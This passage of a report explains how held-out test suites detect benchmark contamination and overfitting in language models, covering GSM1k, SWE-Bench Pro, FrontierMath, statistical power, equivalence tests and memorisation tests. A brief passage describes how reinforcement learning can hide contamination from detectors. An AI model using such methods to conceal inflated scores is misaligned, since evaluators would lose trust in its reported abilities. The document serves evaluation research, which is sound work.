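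Zhang and colleagues also offer two explanations for the leading models' good results. The developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This explanation also fits the fact that memorising an easy suite adds little to a strong model's score. The absence of a gap therefore shows that the leading models' GSM8K scores were about right, but not that GSM8K had stayed out of their training data.

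### The forerunner in image recognition

Zhang and colleagues modelled their study on *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers competed to build the model that labelled its test photographs most accurately. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

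Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. These drops are larger than most of those on GSM1k, but they don't seem to come from a decade of tuning models to the same test. The models stayed in mostly the same order, and each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have had the most inflated scores and gained less on the new one.

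Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they selected photographs whose labels annotators had confirmed more readily, the drop in ImageNet accuracy disappeared.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the new test's extra difficulty to the way Recht and colleagues had matched its photographs to ImageNet's. The matching relied on the share of annotators who agreed with a photograph's label, estimated from only a few judgements per photograph. The candidates for the new test were on average less clear than ImageNet's photographs, so a candidate that appeared to match a clear ImageNet photograph was often a less clear one whose annotators happened to agree with the label. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy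 remained unexplained.

The same thing can happen to any evaluator who selects new tasks using a noisy measure of difficulty. Collecting more judgements per task would reduce the error, and so would drawing candidates from a pool already close in difficulty to the public suite.

### Calculating the adjusted gap

The adjusted gap is a model's gap minus the reference models' average gap. The subtraction accounts for any remaining difference in difficulty between the suites. Suppose a model scores 90% on the public suite and 82% on the held-out suite, while reference models average 71% and 68%. The model's gap is 8 points and theirs is 3, so the adjusted gap is 5 points.

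This subtraction assumes that harder tasks cost every model the same number of points, which is unlikely near the top of the scale. A model that already solves 90% of the tasks has few borderline successes to lose. A common alternative is to compare odds, meaning the number of tasks a model solves for each one it fails. The suspect model's odds fall from 9.0 to 4.6, or by a factor of 1.98. The reference models' odds fall from 2.4 to 2.1, or by a factor of 1.15. Statisticians usually take the logarithms of such ratios so that they can subtract them:

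ln(1.98) − ln(1.15) = 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54

Applying the reference models' drop to the suspect model converts this back into points. If the suspect model's odds had also fallen by a factor of 1.15, it would have scored 88.7% on the held-out suite, a loss of 1.3 points to difficulty rather than the 3 that simple subtraction assumed. It actually scored 82%, which leaves 6.7 points unexplained instead of 5.

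The log-odds scale is also an assumption, and some kinds of difficulty may not follow it. If the two methods give very different answers, the reference models are probably too far from the suspect model in ability to be a good guide. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX were an extreme case. A weak model's fall from 3% to 2% is the same change in log-odds as a stronger model's fall from 90% to 86%. Near-identical scores from very weak models therefore cannot rule out a difference in difficulty that matters for strong ones.

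Better reference models are hard to find. A model trained before GSM8K appeared in 2021 cannot have seen it, but is far weaker than any model worth testing today. For a suite published in 2026, evaluators can use models from 2025, which are much closer in capability to current ones. Those models will also fall behind, and each new generation will have had a chance to train on the suite.

Evaluators could instead use current models from developers they trust, or compare all the suspect models with one another. Both approaches risk including models fitted to the public suite. If 2 of the reference models' 3 points in the example came from contamination, the real difference in difficulty was 1 point and the adjusted gap should have been 7. If all the models are contaminated to a similar degree, comparing them won't reveal it. People can also serve as a reference, as they did for GSM1k, but they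 may find different tasks difficult than models do.

### Splitting a pool, writing a match or waiting for new material

GSM1k and ImageNetV2 each match an existing suite with newly written or newly collected tasks. Building a new match is often the only option for a public suite already in wide use. The evaluators have to reconstruct someone else's procedure, sometimes years later, and any departure from it can make the new tasks easier or harder.

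Someone designing a benchmark from scratch can match the two sets by making all the tasks together and choosing at random which to publish. The sets then differ only by chance. But both come from the same writers and sources, so a developer who learns their patterns from the public set will do better on the secret set too.

SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark from Scale AI, is close to this design. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks of the same general kind as those in SWE-bench Verified. They divided the tasks into three sets:

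| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks and results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks for checking overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private code | Scale keeps the tasks but publishes results |

Scale divided the public and held-out tasks by project. This stops a model from learning about a project from the public tasks and using that knowledge on the held-out ones. It also makes the match less exact, because some projects are much harder than others. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some projects, while certain models solved more than 50% from others. If projects' average scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages for groups of 11 and 12 projects would typically differ by about 6 points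 by chance. Reference models are therefore still necessary.

The held-out tasks are also not fully secret, because their code is on the internet and a developer may have trained on it without knowing that Scale had chosen it. Scale picked projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code, hoping that companies would leave such code out of their training data. If a developer trained on both groups of projects anyway, both scores would rise and the gap would stay small.

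The held-out set is the largest of the three and the only one built to match the public tasks. Scale does not appear to have published any comparison between the held-out and public sets, so the held-out set has not yet provided any public evidence about overfitting. Scale Labs reserves it for future analysis and internal evaluations, and says its results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

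In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, which uses private code from startups. GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale took the lower scores as evidence that models are less able to solve new problems in private code. That may be true, but the startups' code could also just be harder to work on, since nobody selected it to match the public projects.

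Later results allow a rough check. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, has copied newer commercial scores from Scale's leaderboard. Four of these models used the same harness on both sets:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

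If harder commercial tasks were the only cause of the gaps, all four should be fairly similar, but GPT-5.4's is 11 points larger than Claude Opus 4.6's. The published margins of error imply an uncertainty of about 10 points either way in that difference, which compares the largest of the four gaps with the smallest. A model might also be better suited to the kind of software that startups write. The figures would justify a closer look at GPT-5.4, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI fitted it to the public set.

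Comparing scores from different harnesses can produce much larger gaps. Scale AI's early runs limited a model to 50 steps and $2 per task, but its later runs allowed up to 250 steps with no cost limit. GPT-5 has a public score of 41.8%, probably from the later runs, and Deng and colleagues list it at 15.7% on the commercial set. The gap is 26 points, and most of it probably comes from the bigger budget.

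Evaluators can also make tasks from material that did not exist when the model was trained. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ArxivRollBench, which does this with new papers from the preprint site arXiv. Every six months, a program turns recent papers into three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or pick the passage that comes next. Liang and colleagues use each edition once and then publish it so others can check the results.

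This approach is cheap, and the tasks only have to stay secret for a short time. The generator also seems stable. When Liang and colleagues ran it 32 times on the same computer science papers, Llama3-8B's scores had a standard deviation of less than 1 point. It is difficult, however, to find a public suite to compare the new tasks with. Liang and colleagues use existing benchmarks from the same subject areas and calculate a "rugged score", which is the gap between a model's public and new scores divided by their average. A model with 80% on the public benchmark and 30% on the new one would get 0.91. Some Phi and Qwen models got more than 1, which Liang and colleagues interpret as severe overestimation.

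A simpler explanation for at least some of these results is that the models could not handle the test format. The researchers cut off each answer after 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, which seriously handicaps a model that reasons at length before answering. When asked to put computer science sentences in order, Phi4-Reasoning scored 2%, although guessing among four options should give about 25%. Qwen3-14B scored 4.7%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31%. Contamination of public benchmarks cannot explain below-chance scores on a new one.

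A fairer test would compare two editions of ArxivRollBench, which have the same format. A model trained after the 2024 edition became public may have seen its questions but cannot have seen the newest ones. Reference models from before 2024 could show whether the questions from newer papers are harder.

### How faulty tasks create false gaps

A task is faulty if a correct answer can fail or a wrong one can pass. When faults affect both suites equally, they lower or raise both scores and mostly cancel out in the comparison. But if one suite has more of them, they create a score gap unrelated to training.

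Suppose a model solves 90% of sound tasks but passes only 20% of faulty ones. If 20% of the public tasks and 30% of the held-out tasks are faulty, it will score 76% on the public suite and 69% on the held-out suite. The gap is the difference in fault rates multiplied by the difference in success rates, or 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.07.

Reference models only partly correct for this. A weaker model that solves 50% of sound tasks and 10% of faulty ones would have a gap of 4 points, leaving the stronger model with an adjusted gap of 3 points that isn't due to targeted optimization. The weaker model loses less because it would have failed many of the faulty tasks even if they had been sound.

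Fault rates this high are realistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original software environment, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task in a separate process, which identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

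Many of the faults make correct solutions fail. In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line of text, but the hidden tests require two. Other tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Lenient tests could explain many of those passes, and memory of the original programmers' code could explain some too, as on SWE-bench Verified.

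OpenAI audited only the public tasks. Scale made the held-out tasks by the same process, so they probably have similar faults, but nobody outside the company can check. Repairing the public set can also make it a worse match for the held-out one. Morph reports that Scale released a second version of the public set in September 2026, with 642 validated tasks. Unless Scale has screened the held-out set in the same way, the public tasks may now be easier, and a model with no prior exposure to them could score higher on them for that reason alone.

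Errors in secret tasks are especially likely to go unnoticed, because outsiders who might catch them never see the tasks. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private, although OpenAI, which paid for the set, has access to some of them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them.

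Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the corrected version of the benchmark, dated June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. An evaluator who had compared scores on the uncorrected problems with scores on a cleaner public suite would have found gaps for all developers, whether or not they had optimized for the public suite.

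Faults are also common among the tasks that look hardest. The Terminal-Bench team selected difficult tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. On one benchmark, the software never triggered the events the task depended on, so every attempt timed out. An evaluator who tries to match a difficult public suite by keeping only the new tasks that models fail will collect many broken ones.

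Checking only failed tasks for faults causes the opposite problem, because repairing or removing the faulty ones raises scores on the audited suite. Evaluators therefore need to audit both suites the same way, preferably with reviewers who don't know which suite a task belongs to, and decide which tasks to exclude before seeing the suspect model's results.

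## How large a distortion a held-out suite can detect

Even if a held-out suite matches a public one perfectly, a model will rarely get the same score on both, because each suite contains only some of the tasks its writers could have chosen. Evaluators can reliably detect a gap of 4 or 5 points with about 1,200 tasks in each suite, but they may miss a gap of 20 points with only 50 held-out tasks. They would need about 25,000 tasks in each suite to detect a gap of 1 point, which can decide first place on a leaderboard.

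### Calculating the smallest detectable gap

If a model would solve a fraction *p* of all the tasks that might have gone into a suite, the standard error of its score on *n* of those tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so for a model that would solve 80% of problems like these, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points.

The gap between two scores contains the random error of both. For suites with independently chosen tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)), where *n*₁ is the number of public tasks and *n*₂ the number of held-out tasks.

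Evaluators who accept a 5% false-alarm rate should flag a gap only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a gap that large, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. But a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would cross this threshold only half the time, since random error is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. To cross the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The two numbers add up to 2.80:

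smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

This uses the same *p* for both suites, which is accurate enough when the gap is small. Evaluators who care only about positive gaps can use 2.49 instead of 2.80, but they would then ignore the negative gaps of developers who want a low score.

The table applies the formula to three pairs of suites, with an assumed accuracy for each.

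| Public and held-out suites | Tasks | Assumed accuracy | Standard error of the gap | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and GSM1k | 1,319 and 1,205 | 80% | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public and held-out sets | 731 and 858 | 60% | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| FrontierMath, original split | 250 and 50 | 40% | 7.6 points | 21 points |

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had access to all of the solutions except those for a 50-problem holdout. If OpenAI had trained on the other 250 problems and this had raised its score on them by 10 percentage points, a comparison with the holdout would have had only about a 26% chance of detecting the difference.

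The largest gaps Zhang and colleagues found, about 8 points, are well above the 4.5 points in the table. Phi-2's 6-point drop is less clear-cut. At its accuracy of a little over 50%, the standard error of the gap is 2 points, so the drop is about three standard errors. Smaller gaps are detectable when accuracy is close to 100%. For a model that solves 95% of problems, the smallest detectable gap on these two suites is 2.4 points.

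Halving the detectable gap requires four times as many tasks. At 80% accuracy, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,800 tasks in each suite.

Enlarging only the held-out suite soon stops helping. With 300 public tasks and 40% accuracy, the public score alone has a standard error of 2.8 points, so even an infinitely large held-out suite could not bring the smallest detectable gap below about 8 points.

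The public score has random error even though the public tasks are fixed and anyone can run them again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions that could have been included. Estimates of the broader accuracy are less certain, because the benchmark's questions may happen to be easier or harder than usual. The public and held-out suites have no tasks in common, so a gap between their scores can only be interpreted in terms of the broader accuracy. An honest developer can score well on the public suite just because its tasks happen to suit the model.

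### Tasks from the same source

The formula assumes that each task provides independent information. Tasks from the same code repository are often similar, and a model that fails one may also fail the others. Ten tasks from one repository therefore provide less information than ten tasks from ten different repositories.

The correlation ρ describes how similar results are on tasks from the same repository. It is roughly the share of the variation in results that lies between repositories rather than within them. With *m* tasks from each repository, the variance of a score is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tasks, a multiplier called the design effect.

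SWE-Bench Pro has about 66 public tasks per repository and 72 held-out ones. If the correlation between results on tasks from the same repository (ρ) is 0.05, the design effects are 4.3 and 4.5, so the 731 public tasks give about as much information as 171 independent ones, and the 858 held-out tasks about as much as 190. The smallest detectable gap rises from 7 points, if all tasks were independent, to about 14.5.

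That value of ρ is a plausible assumption. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the correlation in 129 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories. The median was 0.034, and 90% of the values lay between 0.007 and 0.073. For SWE-Bench Pro, the median gives a smallest detectable gap of 12.5 points, and the ends of that range give gaps of about 8 and 17 points. Much of the correlation arose because some repositories have harder tasks than others. When Qiu removed the effect of task difficulty, the median fell to 0.012, which would give a gap of about 9 points.

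Adding tasks from the same repositories hardly reduces the smallest detectable gap. With ρ at 0.05 and the same 23 repositories, it would still be about 13 points even with an unlimited number of tasks. Doubling the number of repositories without adding any tasks would lower it to about 11. A held-out suite of programming tasks should therefore take a few tasks from each of many repositories.

The problem is much worse when evaluators make tasks by changing the names and numbers in a template. GSM-Symbolic applies this method to GSM8K problems, and Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between problems from the same template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10. Error bars that ignored the shared templates were almost equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates, the 95% error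 bars contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found similar problems on established benchmarks. He compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions. The clustered errors were three times as large on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages.

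Clustered standard errors work poorly with few sources, because evaluators have too little data to estimate how much the sources differ. Qiu tested a related method that repeatedly resamples whole repositories. With eight repositories, its 95% error bars contained the true score 91% of the time. That fell to 53% with two repositories and 0% with one.

Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier models' results. On SWE-bench Verified, estimates from ten earlier submissions predicted the extra uncertainty for a typical new submission to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories, and estimates from three were nearly as accurate. But the correlation varies between models, so an evaluator should check it again once the suspect model's results are in.

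### Repeated runs and reference models

A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators can average out this run-to-run noise by repeating the test, but that doesn't change which tasks are in the suite. Miller separates the two sources of error in this formula for the variance of a score:

variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

Here *V* is the variation in difficulty between tasks, *W* is the average noise on a single task, *K* is the number of attempts at each task and *n* is the number of tasks. Only *W* shrinks as *K* grows.

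In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. *V* is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, so unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. With two suites of 500 tasks each, the smallest detectable gap would fall from 8.9 points with one attempt per task to 6.3 with four, and no number of attempts would bring it below 5.1. If the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others, *W* is zero and repetition doesn't reduce the variance.

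How much repetition helps therefore depends on the tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, gives an example from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Models averaged about 83% on both questions about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies, but they were more consistent across attempts on the table questions. Evaluators would gain more from repeating the fallacy questions.

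Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At zero temperature, a model may always solve a task it would otherwise have solved 60% of the time, and always fail one it would have solved 40% of the time. The noise then becomes a difference between tasks, which running each task more times cannot remove.

Subtracting the gap of reference models also cancels some of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. This works best when the models tend to fail on the same tasks. For *k* reference models of similar accuracy to the suspect, the smallest detectable adjusted gap is the figure from the first formula multiplied by

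√((1 − *r*)(1 + 1/*k*))

where *r* is the correlation between any two models' results across tasks. With five reference models and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.77. The smallest detectable gap would fall from 4.5 points to 3.5 for GSM8K and GSM1k, and from 21 to 16 for FrontierMath. The 8-point limit for a public suite of 300 tasks would fall to about 6. If the models also struggle with the same repositories, the adjustment will cancel some of the error from related tasks.

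A single reference model with the same correlation gives a multiplier of exactly 1. It still corrects for any difference in the suites' difficulty, but it adds as much noise as it removes. With a correlation below 0.5, it would make the comparison noisier. Repeated runs help because they remove noise that lowers the correlation between the models' results.

Comparing two models on one suite takes far fewer tasks than comparing one model's scores on two suites. About 727 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models if their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no run-to-run noise. Miller gives the figure as 969 because his example makes an error in subtracting the covariance.

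Keller and colleagues get narrower error bars with a statistical model that estimates every question's difficulty and every AI model's ability at the same time. They tried it on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, and evaluators can check some of these against the data.

### When the suite is very small

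The factor of 2.80 relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that random errors follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it for suites with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it fails on the small, specialist benchmarks that are becoming common.

In simulations of tens of thousands of test results with known true scores, error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The error bars were also too narrow when comparing scores from two independent sets. Error bars that are too narrow produce too many false alarms, so an evaluator who expects to wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers may accuse more.

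The usual formula for standard error fails most visibly at extreme scores. If a model solves all 50 tasks in a held-out suite, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model would never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which here runs from 93% to 100%. They also provide simple code for Bayesian intervals, which performed well in their simulations. For small sets of related questions, the only method they tested that worked properly was a Bayesian model that accounted for the relationships.

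The first formula is still good enough for planning, because its error for a 50-task suite at 40% accuracy is small compared with the detectable gap of 21 points. For the analysis, evaluators should use one of the better intervals.

### How many flags are correct

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, more than 5% of flagged developers may be honest. Suppose evaluators test 30 developers, 6 of whom have gamed the public suite. With 80% power, they will flag on average 4.8 of those 6 and 1.2 of the 24 honest developers, so one flag in five is false. With 30% power, they will flag on average only 1.8 of the 6 but still 1.2 honest developers, so two flags in five are false.

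Flags become less reliable when gaming is rare:

| Developers gaming the suite | Power | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 80% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 6 of 30 | 30% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 2 of 30 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 2 of 30 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 30% |

The chance of flagging at least one of 24 honest developers would be 71% if the errors were independent, but they are correlated because every developer's model attempts the same tasks. Evaluators may flag many honest developers at once if the held-out suite happens to be hard, and none if it happens to be easy. Adjusting for reference models removes some of this shared error.

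Low power also exaggerates the gaps that evaluators find. With a standard error of 1.6 points, as for GSM8K and GSM1k, evaluators have a 30% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.3 points. Only measured gaps above 3.1 points are statistically significant, and those will average 4.1 points, almost twice the true size. Significant results in psychology shrank on replication partly for the same reason.

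Evaluators who test many developers can reduce false flags by requiring stronger evidence. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 30 developers, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors and lowers the chance of flagging at least one honest developer to about 4%. But it also raises the smallest detectable gap between GSM8K and GSM1k from 4.5 to 6.4 points and lowers the power to detect a 4.5-point gap to 37%.

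A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are false. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for traces of contamination in a model's internal activity, recommends it for audits of many models or benchmarks. The choice of correction can also change the conclusions of ordinary leaderboards. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the differences between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction.

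Evaluators could also retest the flagged developers on a second set of fresh tasks. If the two tests were independent, 80% power would leave 3.8 correct flags and fewer than 0.1 false ones. The real improvement would be smaller because both tests would use the same public score, so a developer who was lucky on the public suite would be more likely to be flagged in both.

### Why a clean result may mean little

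Finding no significant gap is evidence of honesty only if the test could have found one. In the example with 6 gaming developers and 30% power, evaluators would leave 27 developers unflagged, 4.2 of whom had gamed the suite. Gamers would make up 16% of the unflagged developers, compared with 20% of all developers. With 80% power, their share of the unflagged developers would fall to 5%.

Evaluators who want to clear a developer need a different test, called an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would treat as unimportant, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the adjusted gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero, they conclude that any gap is too small to matter. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure allows a 5% chance of error at each end.

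Suppose a model scores 1 point lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, after any adjustment for difficulty. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points. An evaluator with a margin of 5 points can clear the developer, but one with a margin of 3 points should report that the test was inconclusive, even though the gap is far from statistically significant.

The next table shows the largest positive gap a model could still have if its two scores were equal. The last column shows the smallest margin that would give a model with no true gap an 80% chance of passing.

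| Comparison | Gap still possible after equal scores | Smallest margin for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and GSM1k | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, independent tasks | 4.1 points | 7.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, correlation of 0.05 | 8.5 points | 15 points |
| FrontierMath, original split | 12.5 points | 22 points |

Equivalence testing, which clears a developer only if the distortion is shown to be smaller than a set margin, needs slightly more data than testing for a distortion. With a margin of 3 points and 80% accuracy, each suite needs about 3,000 tasks. But equivalence testing also gives developers a reason to want a good test. Under the usual rule, a developer with something to hide benefits from a small suite because it is unlikely to flag anyone. An equivalence rule removes that benefit, since a suite that small cannot clear anyone.

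The margin should depend on how the score will be used. A 5-point margin might suit a buyer deciding whether a model is broadly competent, but it would be too wide for judging a 2-point lead over a competitor. Even a narrow interval cannot rule out training on similar tasks, because such training inflates both the original and held-out scores.

*GIM* (2026) reports a clean result that needs this kind of analysis. It compared ability estimates from the benchmark's public and private tasks for 47 model configurations. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public tasks.

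A high correlation is weak evidence here because it mostly reflects how widely the models differ in ability. The estimates covered about 3 units on the log-odds scale, and inflating a score from 50% to 55% would move a model by only 0.2 units, which would hardly show on a plot. The sizes of the differences are more informative. Even the 95th percentile was only about one standard error, so a large advantage for any one model is unlikely. An equivalence test for each model would put an explicit limit on its gap, but it would miss inflation shared by all the models if the developers had used those same models to match the two scales.

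### How tests for memorised text compare

Evaluators can also check for contamination directly by testing whether a model has memorised the public tasks. These tests don't need a held-out suite, and they can detect leaks that barely affect the score. Suppose 5% of a public suite has leaked, and the model is 20 points more accurate on the leaked tasks. The gap between its public and held-out scores is then 1 point. If the model scores about 80%, detecting that gap would take about 25,000 tasks per suite. A memorisation test that caught half the leaked tasks and wrongly flagged 2% of the others could detect the same leak with about 300 tasks.

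The calculation depends on knowing those two error rates. In a common version of the test, the evaluator gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test gives the wrong result, using seven openly available models on MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. All seven models predate the 2026 contest and four predate the 2025 one, so most matches on the AIME problems should be false positives.

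When the models saw 60% of each AIME problem, none reproduced the rest exactly. When they saw 80%, they reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, or 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can easily guess. A looser rule that counted close matches wrongly flagged 2.1% of cases even when the models saw only 60%.

The same thing happened on MATH-500. With 60% of the text visible and the looser rule, Anand flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most 8 words hidden, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 hidden. He then discounted problems that models from other families could also complete. This cut the model's overall rate from 22.6% to 11.4%, while the rates for the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family fell below 2%. The remaining matches are much better evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised part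 of the test. Reference models serve the same purpose for a held-out suite.

The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems. DeepSeek trained that model further to produce a new one, which Anand flagged on only 1.6% of problems after the correction. The new model may have kept the benefit of the contamination while losing the ability to recite the text, though Anand cautions that this is not proven.

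A developer may be able to produce the same effect deliberately. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, as Anand summarises it, found that a short round of reinforcement learning could hide contamination introduced by earlier training. It also found that detectors did little better than chance on reasoning models trained on worked solutions to the test problems.

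Some tests offer stronger protection against false positives. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in random orders. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file would favor the published order only by chance. However, a developer could remove the evidence by shuffling or paraphrasing the questions before training.

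A test with a low false-positive rate can still have low power. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) argues that contamination audits should report which exposed fractions they could have detected, since a p-value doesn't show this. A memorisation test addresses what fraction of the tasks a model has seen, while a held-out suite addresses how much its score is inflated. Evaluators who have the resources for both should run both, because a model that has stopped reciting the public tasks may still do worse on new ones.

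### Testing held-out suites on models known to be gamed

The power figures for held-out suites are calculated, and very few studies have checked them on models whose scores researchers had deliberately inflated. The formula gives the chance of detecting a gap of a given size, but not how large a gap a particular kind of gaming will produce. Existing experiments don't quite measure that either. For example, Hasan and colleagues tested their deliberately overfitted models on a different kind of benchmark rather than a matched one.

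*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) estimates how much contamination inflates scores by comparing two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The contaminated copy scored 10.8 points higher on average. Its advantage was 18 points on the 2025 AIME but zero on AMC23, another mathematics contest.

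If none of the 18 points carried over to new problems, the model would score 18 points lower on a matched held-out contest than on the public one. But an AIME paper has only 15 problems, and the usual benchmark combines two. With 30 public and 30 held-out problems and one attempt at each, the smallest detectable gap is about 33 points. Evaluators would have roughly a one-in-three chance of catching a model that had trained three times on the entire public test.

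The detection rate could be measured directly and fairly easily with small open models. Researchers could train many copies of one model on different shares of a public suite, some on the exact tasks and others on paraphrases or similar problems. They could then run these and clean copies on the public and held-out suites and count how many they flagged in each group. With 30 copies per group and a true detection rate of 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

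## Keeping the tasks secret through custody, testing and reuse

A held-out suite stops working once a developer has its tasks, and testing a closed model normally requires sending the tasks to the developer's servers. Contracts, neutral test sites and encrypted hardware reduce this risk, but each still requires the evaluator to trust somebody. Published scores also reveal a little about the tasks, although this seems to do less harm in practice, at least on large suites.

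### How testing gives the tasks away

Evaluators can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer never sees the tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of their leading models private. To test one of these models, an evaluator sends each task through an API, the connection outside software uses to reach the model, and the developer's servers receive it as readable text. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

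The developer receives the questions without the answers, but this gives limited protection because experts or a stronger model could work out the answers. The developer may not need them, since Wang and Heckel familiarised models with a test by training them on its questions alone.

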